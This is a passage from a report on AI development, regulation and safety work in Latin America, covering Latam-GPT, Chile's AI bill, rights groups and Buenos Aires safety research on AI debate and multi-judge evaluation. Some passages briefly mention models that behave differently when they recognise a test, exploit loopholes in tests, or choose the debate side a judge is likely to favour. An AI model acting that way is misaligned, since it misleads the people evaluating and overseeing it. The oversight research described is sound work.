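The development bank CAF and Amazon Web Services (AWS) were the project's main outside backers. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*, reported that the first version had about US$550,000 in funding and was trained on AWS. CENIA planned further training in 2026 on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. Particle.news put the machine's cost at US$4.5 million to US$5 million. WIRED's *Latam-GPT* reported a projected investment of US$10 million for the whole computing centre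 and described a cluster of 96 H200 chips.

In October, Microsoft agreed to give CENIA technical help and US$250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud service, to be used by February 2027. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) notes that this is computing capacity rather than cash, and that Latam-GPT was already running on Azure. CENIA had trained the model, which is based on one from Meta, on Amazon's computers.

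### What the extra training gained and lost

The hardest technical problem was catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. Florez shows that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 73% to 63%. To limit the loss, the team tried making smaller adjustments at each training step and mixing science and mathematics back into the data.

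CENIA released the model without benchmark scores, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests in Spanish in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026). He compared it with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The table gives their scores out of 100.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
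|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choclo: regional culture, machine-generated questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: regional culture, human-reviewed questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scored about two points higher than Llama on Choclo but nearly 16 points lower on academic subjects, a poor trade for most users. Vladimir Araujo, who ran nearly all the tests only once, suspects forgetting (the loss of earlier knowledge during further training). He cannot confirm this because CENIA has not released the version from before fine-tuning. He has co-written a paper with Soto and admires the project, so hostility is unlikely to explain the low scores.

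Regional specialisation has had disappointing results elsewhere too. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, on questions about Latin American culture and found that it did no better than medium-sized general models such as GPT-4.1-mini.

### What the project teaches about safety

Building Latam-GPT taught the team to obtain and clean data, divide a large model among many chips, and notice when training has damaged it. They also learned to write tests, including Choclo, which draws on a public database of facts about the region, and Trueque, which grew out of six months of conversations with Latin American users. An AI safety institute would need people with these skills, and very few in the region have been able to practise them on a model this large.

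Safety expertise requires more than these skills, however. A question about a Bolivian festival has a correct answer that nobody is trying to hide. To find out whether a model would help with a biological weapon, testers must try to get around its refusals, judge whether its answers would help a novice, and keep the dangerous details secret. They need other methods to find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Nothing in the published account of Latam-GPT suggests that the team practised any of these methods.

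CENIA does not appear to have published a safety evaluation. The model card has no adversarial test results. According to the card, a technical report is coming "soon", but a few searches in early December found neither the report nor any safety results. The project does have an ethics team, led by CENIA researcher Gabriela Arriagada, whose comments to WINK News were about how well the data represents Latin American cultures.

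Safety tests would be particularly useful because the team started from Meta's base model rather than the chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Latam-GPT's refusals therefore depend heavily on CENIA's own fine-tuning. Florez lists a third training stage, alignment, which uses preferred and rejected answers to change a model's behaviour. Developers often use it to teach refusals. Only the first two stages appear in the model card. The team may have skipped alignment, left it for a later version or done it without documenting it.

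As a basic check, researchers could give Latam-GPT and Meta's chat version the same dangerous requests in Spanish and Portuguese and compare how often each refuses. Latam-GPT's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes of memory, so one of the Tarapacá cluster's twelve nodes could run it. If CENIA also released the version before fine-tuning, researchers could study how each stage of training changes a model's refusals and knowledge.

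For now, CENIA leaves safety largely to whoever uses the model. In the model card, it makes product developers responsible for filters, evaluations and limits, and warns against using Latam-GPT in health or education without additional controls. Yet Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) reported that several Chilean municipalities were already testing it to reduce school dropout and improve public health services. Municipalities are much less able to evaluate the model than CENIA, which built it.

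### An AI bill caught between two governments

Boric's government introduced Chile's AI bill (no. 16821-19) in 2024, and Congress merged it with a bill from 2023 (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, 2025). By June 2026, the Chamber of Deputies had passed the bill and it was before the Senate's committee on science and the future, according to the national chamber of commerce's legislative tracker (CNC, *Movimientos proyectos semanas del 15 al 19 de junio*, 2026).

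The bill's four risk levels are unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026), the bill would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. It would put stricter duties on AI used in education, employment, health and policing. A municipality that used Latam-GPT to identify pupils likely to drop out would probably face those duties, but CENIA would not face them merely for publishing the model.

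A public authority would supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean tax unit that rises with inflation. The 2024 text gave this role to the country's new data protection agency, with a technical council on AI to advise the government. Auditing would make the role more demanding than that of Peru's digital government office.

The bill also provides for sandboxes and help for smaller companies. José Luis Ambrosy, a Chilean lawyer interviewed by Deslandes, thinks this combination resolves the tension between innovation and protection. Sandboxes could also train regulators by letting them see systems fail before they go on sale, but only if the agency has staff to take part in the tests. Chile's Transparency Council warned in 2024 that regulating too early could hold back innovation. It also criticised the bill as weak on transparency where the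 risks were higher.

In August, President José Antonio Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and planned to replace all of it, looking to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment (T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026)). By October she was preparing a more flexible version without risk categories. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that she wants to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level, and that the choice between innovation and safety is a false one.

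She is right that the two can go together, but her plan, as the press has described it, lacks a public body that evaluates AI. Singapore and the United States both combine such a body with relatively light rules. Without risk categories, Chile's regulator would also need some other way to decide which systems to examine first. Experts consulted for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) were concerned that cutting bureaucracy could leave people's rights unprotected.

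The president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that handles relations with Congress then raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the minister's draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology companies write off the full cost of their investments at once.

In early November the Senate committee stopped waiting for the government's replacement text and unanimously approved the bill in principle, which made it ready for a vote by the full Senate. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, including the government's. A news search found no report that the government had met the deadline, so the European-style text it had promised for months to replace was still before the Senate in early December.

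### Is a regional model worth building?

Supporters of Latam-GPT argue that people learn to build models by building them. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's general manager, believes the region now has the technical capacity to develop AI models. Florez argues that whoever owns the models will capture the productivity gains while everyone else pays rent. Foreign developers also neglect some knowledge, and Latam-GPT's promoters estimate that Spanish makes up only about 4% of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%.

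*Web search in Latin America* (2026) offers some evidence that this neglect affects users. Its researchers asked three search engines and four AI assistants about some 1,901 recent events in nine countries. The assistants reproduced the search engines' unequal coverage and sometimes made it worse, with less local and less varied news. A regional model would not solve this by itself, because the problem lies in which web pages an assistant retrieves, and an assistant built on Latam-GPT could rely on the same foreign sources.

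Critics of this approach would rather invest in data. Vladimir Araujo points out that new models soon overtake old ones, while a good collection of regional texts can improve any model, either through cheaper fine-tuning or by letting the model look things up in it. Brookings describes LoRA, a method that adds small trainable parts to an existing model and can adapt it in days. The adapted model keeps the original's built-in assumptions, a drawback Latam-GPT shares because it is built on Llama.

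Early download figures also favour the critics. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page listed 891 downloads for the language model and 1,980 for a much smaller CENIA tool for assessing text. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one hospital system could serve thousands of people from a single copy, but these figures don't suggest a large community of developers.

The argument from independence is weaker than the argument from expertise. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes AI as a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes technical capability possible, and capability may or may not raise productivity. In this account, power lies with whoever controls the conditions for the rest, such as chips, cloud services and capital. Countries outside the frontier can therefore adopt AI widely and govern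 it competently without controlling what it runs on. The paper is conceptual and uses Chile to illustrate its argument, not to test it.

Chile leads the regional index and coordinated dozens of institutions across borders to build Latam-GPT, yet it still needed an American base model, chips and cloud services. CENIA has some independence because it holds its own copy of the model, which Meta cannot switch off remotely. But the model is still under Meta's licence, and a better successor would probably depend on another foreign developer releasing its work.

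The roughly US$550,000 spent on the first version of the model would have paid for a few evaluators for a few years, but not for a national institute. Some of the support could not have gone to regulators anyway, because it came as cloud credits, which cannot pay salaries. The region got a trained team, a large body of data and two new benchmarks, which is reasonable value for the money even if few people use the model.

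The case for spending on evaluation is much stronger in the next round, because another version of Latam-GPT would teach the team less than the first one did and would soon fall behind newer models. CENIA could instead use part of its Azure credits and its time on the Tarapacá cluster to test Latam-GPT and other open models for dangerous behaviour. It would still need money for specialists' salaries, which neither Microsoft's credits nor the tax break in Lincolao's draft would provide.

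## University centres, rights groups and the dispute over which risks to study

While CENIA builds AI models, other Latin American institutions study how AI affects people's rights and try to influence policymakers. Several worked on privacy, free expression and internet policy long before generative AI, and they know courts, regulators and legislatures better than the region's newer safety groups do. But catastrophic risk is not one of their main subjects, and some of their researchers think it already gets too much attention.

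### Five established bodies

The Center for Technology and Society (CETyS) at the University of San Andrés, near Buenos Aires, dates from 2007. Its subjects include AI, data protection, cybersecurity, competition and internet governance, according to *CETyS*, a profile on the website of the digital government conference ICEGOV. The centre also directed a study of how ready Latin American courts are for AI. An essay published by the university draws on that study to discuss what happens when public officials rely on a language model. It is unclear whether any court changed its practice because of the study. Levy Daniel, who wants the region to join international safety discussions, is a research associate at the centre.

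Brazil's Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) has a centre with the same English name at its law school in Rio de Janeiro. Luca Belli directs it, along with a project on digital policy in the BRICS countries, according to Digital Watch's *DC-DNSI*, a summary of an international discussion on AI governance. The centre is connected to policymaking mainly through people. It brings regulators and ministry officials to its events, and one of its researchers, Bianca Kremer, is also listed under CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, on an event programme. These connections are good, but they don't show that the centre changed a particular bill.

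In Colombia, the Universidad de los Andes runs Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos, a project that tracks how governments use and regulate algorithms. By May 2025 it had identified 400 automated systems in the Colombian state. By 3 July 2026 its regulation database held 716 AI rules and proposed rules in 23 countries and territories, about 85% of them in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina and Peru. The database lists 212 for Brazil, ten times the number of Brazilian bills in the Niubox count, partly because it includes binding rules and measures by states and cities.

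Juan David Gutiérrez, an associate professor at the university who works on the project, wrote UNESCO's 2026 guide to nine ways of regulating AI. *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a presentation hosted on the Buenos Aires city government's website, also lists a 2024 consultation paper on regulation. The project therefore has a documented way to reach lawmakers, who can use its databases as well as general principles.

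In a report for R3D, a Mexican digital rights group outside the universities, Macías (2025) examines predictive systems in public services, with cases from Argentina, Chile and Colombia. The report also sets out governments' human rights obligations when they develop such systems. Its effect on Mexican policy is unclear.

Derechos Digitales, founded in 2005, covers the whole region. Its recent subjects include police surveillance, online violence against women, platform workers' rights and the use of private emails to train AI. It has also compared AI sandboxes in Latin America and Europe and found that governments rarely assess how such policies affect human rights.

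| Body | Main concerns | Route into policy |
|---|---|---|
| CETyS, Argentina | Data protection, competition, internet governance | Research on public institutions, such as courts |
| FGV's centre, Brazil | Data and AI regulation | Events with regulators, link to CGI.br |
| Los Andes project, Colombia | Algorithms in government | Public databases, work for UNESCO |
| R3D, Mexico | Predictive systems and human rights | Legal analysis of governments' duties |
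| Derechos Digitales, regional | Surveillance, discrimination, labour, platform power | Courts, legislatures, UN bodies, Meta's Oversight Board |

Derechos Digitales also publishes the clearest figures on staff and money. Its *Anual Report 2025* (Wahnish, 2026) lists 16 staff at the end of the year and revenue of 1.03 billion Chilean pesos, a little over US$1 million. Four other people left during the year, including the research coordinator and the coordinator of research on technology and labour. The money comes from philanthropic foundations and international cooperation agencies, according to the organisation's *How We Are Funded*, and outside auditors check its spending. A few searches turned up no comparable figures for CETyS or the Los Andes project.

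The organisation passes some of that revenue on to smaller groups. In 2025 its two funds received 195 applications and supported 25, with a little over US$130,000 in total. So rights work in the region is also short of money, although it is much older than AI safety work.

### How these groups influence decisions

Of the five, Derechos Digitales has the best-documented case of influence, over Meta's removal of a political poem criticising Argentina's government. Derechos Digitales and another group, Conectando Derechos, sent comments to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board reversed the removal and, according to Wahnish, took the comments into account. This is the organisation's own account, and the Board might have reached the same decision without the comments.

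The group has also tried to influence judges and legislators. In 2025 it submitted a technical opinion to Ecuador's Constitutional Court in a case against the country's new intelligence law, and spoke at a Colombian hearing on digital violence against women. In October 2026 its co-director J. Carlos Lara spoke to legislators from across the Americas about governments' use of AI against crime. According to Derechos Digitales, he warned them about technology platforms and suppliers that collect and analyse personal data on a mass scale in the public sector. Derechos Digitales' *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) and CELE's *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026) responded to the same inquiry by the Organization of American States' free-expression rapporteur.

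In Colombia, a citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía, sought the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, and brought a constitutional action against the agencies responsible. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025) held that public bodies must follow a principle of maximum disclosure for automated decision systems. It requires them to give people enough information to examine how a system performs, unless disclosure would disproportionately harm other rights.

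The court also ordered general standards, which Colombia's inspector general and ombudsman issued on 30 September 2025 in a joint directive, *Estandares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo, 2025). The Colombian rights group Karisma (2025) had commented on the draft and considered it complete and faithful to the ruling. The directive covers the same systems that the Los Andes project catalogues, but it is unclear whether the project influenced the court.

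These routes into policy also affect what the groups study. A court case needs a claimant, a right and someone responsible, and all three are present when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit. Nobody can yet bring a similar case about a model that might later help someone make a biological weapon. The legal skills that make rights groups effective are therefore less useful for catastrophic risks, where most of the work has to happen before anyone is harmed.

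Experts also disagree about whether to weigh risks at all. Levy Daniel cites the rights group Access Now, which objects to the EU's AI Act because it permits some risk to people's rights if companies meet certain conditions. Macías contrasts a human rights framework with a risk-based one. Suppose a welfare algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant in 200. A risk-based regulator might accept that rate if officials monitored it, whereas a rights lawyer would ask what explanation and remedy each rejected person received. Researchers on catastrophic risk take the risk-based approach much further, arguing that even a small probability can justify a lot of work if the possible loss is large enough.

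### What did FGV's event mean by safety?

According to its announcement, FGV's *AI Safety from the Global Majority*, a one-day event in Rio de Janeiro, would explore "what AI safety truly means from the perspective of the global majority" (another term for the Global South) and challenge Western-centred assumptions. The announcement doesn't define AI safety.

The programme suggests that the organisers understood safety as preventing harm from products that people in the region already use. Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, and Uruguay's digital government agency were to discuss regulation. Another session covered AI in medicine, and the centre planned to present its own research on transparency in generative AI. In hands-on workshops, participants would identify the risks of particular technologies and discuss how to reduce them in local conditions.

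One session, on assessing "systemic risk", may have covered frontier risk. It listed speakers from the science ministry and the national cybersecurity committee, but the programme does not specify which risks they would discuss. Systemic risk can mean anything from a failure of critical infrastructure to loss of control over AI.

Companies played a large part in an event meant to question dominant views. Two of the three workshops were about the delivery company iFood and the online marketplace Mercado Libre, and the third covered safety in Meta's Llama models. Participants could learn how companies handle risks in practice, which outsiders rarely see. But a company has an interest in defining safety as whatever its existing procedures can achieve, so a regulator would also need other evidence.

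An open definition lets people with different concerns work together, which is probably why the organisers chose one. It is less useful for deciding what to fund. A ministry with money for five specialists, for example, has to decide whether they should audit hospital software or test models for dangerous abilities.

### Does talk of catastrophe displace present harms?

In *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito*, a Derechos Digitales column from October 2026, Nicole Solano Chavarría argues that technology companies have moved from promising that AI will save humanity to warning that it may destroy it. She says both stories present the technology as an independent force with an inevitable future. In her view, they raise investors' expectations, help companies avoid responsibility and influence regulation in companies' favour. She would rather ask who is developing AI, and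 in whose interest. *The Thin Line*, an essay in the repository of a university in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, goes further and treats existential fear as a deliberate excuse for corporate control.

It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives, but a company can exaggerate a risk for profit and still be partly right about it. Many of the people who warn about catastrophic risk work outside the industry, and the academic-led *International AI Safety Report* also warns about it. A model that exploits loopholes in its tests is a problem for a regulator whether or not it has a will of its own.

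The argument about priorities is stronger. Introducing a Brookings (2025) webinar, Chinasa T. Okolo said that discussions of AI safety often favour Western views and technical risks and neglect wider harms to society. Britain's institute and the *International AI Safety Report* have both dropped bias from their work, so they would offer little help to a Brazilian hospital whose software underestimates the risk to young women.

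There is much less sign of displacement within Latin America, where legislators have paid far more attention to deepfakes and fraud than to loss of control. In Brazil, officials and experts discuss existential risk and the containment of autonomous agents, but public debate concentrates on disinformation, sexual images of minors, discrimination and jobs, according to GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, an O Globo article from September 2026.

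The funding figures are not evidence of displacement either. One unofficial estimate from mid-2026 puts Coefficient Giving's grants for safety work in the region at about US$800,000 in total, less than Derechos Digitales received in 2025 alone. Rights groups can still grow, as CELE did in 2025 when it gained two researchers and new donors. These figures are too few to rule out some competition for funds. Both fields depend heavily on foreign donors, so a change in foundations' priorities could hurt either.

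Critics could answer that the displacement happens abroad and reaches Latin America later. If foreign institutes write most of the tests and ANPD adopts them, ANPD will be testing for the harms those institutes chose. This is a good reason for the region to develop its own tests, including for discrimination, but it does not mean that nobody in the region should work on catastrophic risk.

Present harms also lack attention for reasons that have little to do with worry about human extinction. Derechos Digitales' *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región*, an October 2026 study of Brazil, Colombia and Peru, found that comprehensive bills stall or shrink while narrow, reactive ones advance. It identifies gaps on disinformation, online violence against women, and data centres' use of water and energy. According to Rizzo's *Regulación de la IA en América Latina* (2026), the study attributes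 the stalled bills to geopolitical tension and lobbying by large technology companies.

### The case for working on catastrophic risk in the region

People who favour more work on catastrophic risk argue that an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack could reach Bogotá as easily as London, and that many Latin American governments have fewer resources to respond. At a 2026 summit panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AI's harms cross borders and therefore need international action. Rodríguez (2026) argues in *La IA no se rebeló* that a lack of controls and regulation leaves Latin America exposed.

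They also believe the region can influence how the world governs these risks. Eileen Donahoe told the same panel that middle powers and countries of the global majority could pool their resources. There is a precedent in nuclear weapons, which Latin American states helped regulate without having any. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which they negotiated, banned the weapons from the region, and the nuclear powers later signed a protocol promising to respect the ban.

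The comparison has limits, because the states that signed Tlatelolco could keep weapons off their own territory, while a person in Lima can use a model that runs on a computer in Virginia. Some people who take the risks seriously conclude that an ambitious Chilean or Brazilian would achieve more by moving to the United States, Britain or the EU. On this view, the few specialists who stay should work on problems local institutions can fix, such as biased welfare systems.

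But that argument depends on the choice being between large programmes. So few people in the region work on catastrophic risk that a small team would be a substantial addition, and a few million dollars would pay for one without taking anything from rights groups. The team could test what models do in Spanish and Portuguese and help diplomats judge drafts of international agreements. Taking money from a group like Derechos Digitales to fund it would be a mistake, because the region would lose experience with courts and legislatures that takes years to build.

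The two camps could also use some of the same rules. O Globo reports that in August 2026 a committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved PL 2668/2025, another general AI bill. It would require independent bodies or specialised internal teams to audit high-risk systems regularly under ANPD's criteria. If ANPD gave auditors enough access, they could check the same system for discrimination and for dangerous behaviour. The two checks would need different tests and probably different specialists, so ANPD would have to ask for both explicitly.

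### Gradual disempowerment and economic dependency

Some people see common ground in "gradual disempowerment". In a 2025 paper of that name, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of what these people do, their cooperation and their threat to withdraw it matter less.

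Kulveit and colleagues think automation could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in catastrophe, even if each step looks sensible. A company automates a department because its competitors have done so, and a ministry replaces clerks because the software is faster. These changes then reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying for rules that allow more of it.

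Latin Americans have long made a similar argument about trade. In 1949 Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at ECLAC, argued that countries exporting raw materials would keep falling behind the industrial countries that sold them manufactured goods. Later writers on dependency, such as Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, added that local businesses and politicians could profit from this arrangement and help preserve it. In both accounts, people lose control through ordinary transactions, and a country can grow richer while losing say over its future. Herrera's work on AI in Chile applies much the same reasoning to chips, cloud services and capital.

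A city that uses a foreign AI system to decide welfare claims could experience both processes. At first, clerks check every decision. After a few years, most of them have left, nobody remembers how to assess a claim by hand, and the city cannot afford to change supplier. A dependency theorist would worry that the supplier can now raise its price or dictate terms, while Kulveit and colleagues would worry that nobody, perhaps not even the supplier's staff, still understands or directs the decisions.

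Dependency theory and gradual disempowerment differ in who gains. In dependency theory, people in richer countries and some local elites benefit from poorer countries' weakness. Gradual disempowerment could eventually leave Americans and Chinese with little influence too. The remedies therefore differ. If the city switched to a system built in Chile or Brazil, it would depend less on a foreign company, but its clerks would still lose their role. A successful regional model could even speed up disempowerment by making automation cheaper.

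Dependent countries also had something to bargain with. Industrial economies needed Chilean copper and Mexican oil, so miners could strike and governments could nationalise the industries. Disempowerment is frightening because people would no longer be needed. Latin America still has minerals, energy and a large market to bargain with, so its governments might keep some influence even as workers lost theirs. But a government that earned its income from mines and data centres would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

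Economists have tested Prebisch's claim against more than a century of prices and still disagree about it. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, is mostly a forecast, and it assumes that AI will become able to replace people in most roles. That assumption is more plausible than it was a year ago, but the process has not gone far in Latin America, where fewer than one small firm in ten uses AI.

The idea of gradual disempowerment is still useful because researchers could start measuring it now. The Los Andes project already records which automated systems governments use. It could also record how many people can overrule each system, how often they do so, and whether the agency could still do the work without it. A rights lawyer could use this data to defend a person's right to human review, and a safety researcher could use it to see whether human control was weakening. But the data would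 not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so agreement on gradual disempowerment would not settle the argument over sudden catastrophes.

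## Buenos Aires: a student community and a university research scholarship

Latin America's largest community working on catastrophic AI risk consists mainly of students and volunteers in Buenos Aires. Eitan Sprejer, a physicist, and Luca De Leo, who had left a master's degree in computer science, founded the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) in 2024. It trains people from around the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) and helps them get into research programmes and jobs, in Argentina or abroad. AISAR, a related scholarship at the university, pays advanced students to do AI safety research for six months.

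### From a first course to research

BAISH presents its training as four steps.

| Step | Length | Time per week | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | 13 weeks | 2.5 hours in class, 2 to 3 hours of preparation | Good English |
| Paper-replication workshop | Continuous | At least 5 hours, including preparation | Good English, interest in machine learning |
| Research sprints | Usually a weekend | Not applicable | Team project |
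| AISAR scholarship | Six months | 20 hours | Advanced students, selected by the organisers |

The introductory course follows an online one from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. According to BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, participants study the material at home and discuss it in person on Fridays. Nine sessions cover concepts, and the other four help each participant complete a small project with a mentor. To earn a certificate, participants must attend seven of the nine discussions and finish the project.

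At the Tuesday workshop, participants read a recent AI safety paper and try to reproduce its method in code (BAISH's *AIS Research Workshop*). To do this, they have to make choices that a published summary leaves out, such as how to phrase a test question or when to count an answer as a refusal.

BAISH requires good English for the course and the workshop but doesn't specify a test or score. The requirement is practical because most AI safety research and most of the outside programmes that members go on to are in English. But it could exclude a health official or a legislator's adviser who reads only Spanish, and governments need such people to understand the subject. The timetable also suits students better than people with jobs, because both activities start at 2:30 on a weekday afternoon.

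The research sprints are hackathons run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. De Leo's team won first prize in June 2025 for finding four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI and suggesting ten amendments. Another of his teams came second that September with a toolkit for fixing weaknesses in tests of AI models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

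It is unclear how many newcomers complete all four steps. BAISH's research page lists seven works. Sprejer or De Leo wrote or co-wrote six of them, and the seventh is a master's thesis by Joaquín Machulsky. Sprejer was also an AISAR scholar. The list is therefore better evidence of the founders' ability than of what a typical student can expect from the training.

### The AISAR scholarship

Coefficient Giving recommended a $77,000 grant for the scholarship in March 2025, according to *AI Safety Argentina*, the Good Ventures foundation's record of the award. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé organised the programme at UBA's Institute of Computer Science to pair students with established researchers at the university. Six scholars took part in the first edition, in the second half of 2025. By mid-2026 there were plans for a second edition with 15 scholars.

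Scholars receive a stipend of $600 a month and money for computing (BAISH's *Our Programs*). At 20 hours a week, the stipend comes to about $7 an hour. Stipends for the first six scholars would have cost $21,600, leaving most of the grant for computing, staff and other expenses. Stipends for 15 would cost $54,000.

AISAR also drew on experts from abroad. In October 2025, *Seminario AISAR* (Martinez Suñé, 2025) invited people at the university to an online talk by Joar Skalse, an Oxford-trained researcher, on how AI systems can learn what people want. Later that month, Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex was to speak about testing AI agents in simulated worlds. Another seminar covered Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety.

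Sprejer worked on his AISAR project with Christina Lu, a research fellow at Anthropic. They studied persona vectors, patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can use them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. A 2026 paper that Sprejer co-wrote uses a related method from Lu and colleagues. The scholarship may therefore have contributed to the paper, although the acknowledgements do not mention AISAR.

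It is hard to establish how many papers AISAR has produced, because BAISH lists its members' work without showing which programme supported it. A brief search found no published retrospective on the first edition. A useful one would give the number of applicants, what each scholar produced and what they did next. The organisers and their funder have good reason to publish one soon, because the second edition would more than double the number of scholars.

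### Two studies of how to supervise AI

BAISH members have worked on how to check an AI system's answers when the system knows more than the people checking it. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. It depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 145 contested questions, most of them moral dilemmas. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their earlier answers, which gives the assumption some support. But when they could choose, they tended to pick the side the judge was likely to favour.

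*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examined the judges. The team wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

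The study included 507 human participants across five experiments, as well as several AI judges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. The AI judges in the table were not given a starting belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Groups of people, weighted voting | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
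| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate helped people, whereas talking to a single AI consultant that argued for one answer did not. The improvement was statistically significant, but the percentages appear to represent a rise from only 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. A supervisor who is right 58% of the time is not much better than a coin toss. Weighted voting, which counts confident people's answers more, worked better.

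Among the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Gemma got significantly worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could have been due to chance. GPT-5.2 still finished far ahead of the people, probably because its training data had included many of the relevant facts. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how well AI judges would handle unfamiliar questions.

Using more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of the same model, 16.5% of the judges who were correct but outnumbered gave up their answer during discussion, while only 8.6% of those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. This is a reason for caution about checking an AI system with several copies of one model. However, the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

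No subject specialists verified the experiment's statements. All the human participants were native English speakers, so the results may not carry over to Spanish speakers.

Six of the paper's 17 authors listed FAIR, an AI safety research group at UBA, as an affiliation, and three listed BAISH, which was not the main institution behind the paper. CEGIA, a Brazilian AI governance centre, and Kairos, which supports AI safety groups, funded the work. A prize at a Swiss event provided credits to use Anthropic's models. The team did publishable safety research without a frontier laboratory or its own large computers, but it needed experienced academics.

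*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) studied how to combine AI judges' scores. Ten judges each rated an answer on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. The researchers trained a function *f* to use the judges' scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub>, to predict the score *y* that a user would give, rather than taking the usual average. Training minimised the average of (*f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>10</sub>) − *y*)².

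On 2,000 examples, the simple average explained 49.8% of the variation in users' scores and the best learned function explained 57.8%. A simple linear correction reached 54.4%, so more than half of the improvement did not need a complicated function. When the researchers biased the judges to be too harsh or too generous, the learned functions stayed fairly accurate, while the average's performance fell by up to 40%.

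A language model played the 14 users in this study, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The results therefore show that AI judges can partly predict another AI's ratings, but the method still needs to be tested on real people. Harmlessness was among the qualities that contributed least to the predictions. A developer who trained a model on such scores could end up with answers that people like but that are not safe.

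### What the placement figures show

In a mid-2026 funding appeal, BAISH reported more than 250 members in its WhatsApp community, over 80 participants in its courses and 16 volunteers running its activities. Monthly events usually attracted 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers. Many members do not participate regularly. In late 2025, when the group had just over 150 members, Sprejer said around 30 people were active.

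BAISH also says it was instrumental in placing five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety jobs at organisations such as Apart Research, Equistamp and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It says it helped another 20 people into outside programmes. Its breakdown of these programmes adds up to at least 25 places, so some people presumably attended more than one. Eight of the places were at ML4Good training camps, which take much less time than a six-month fellowship.

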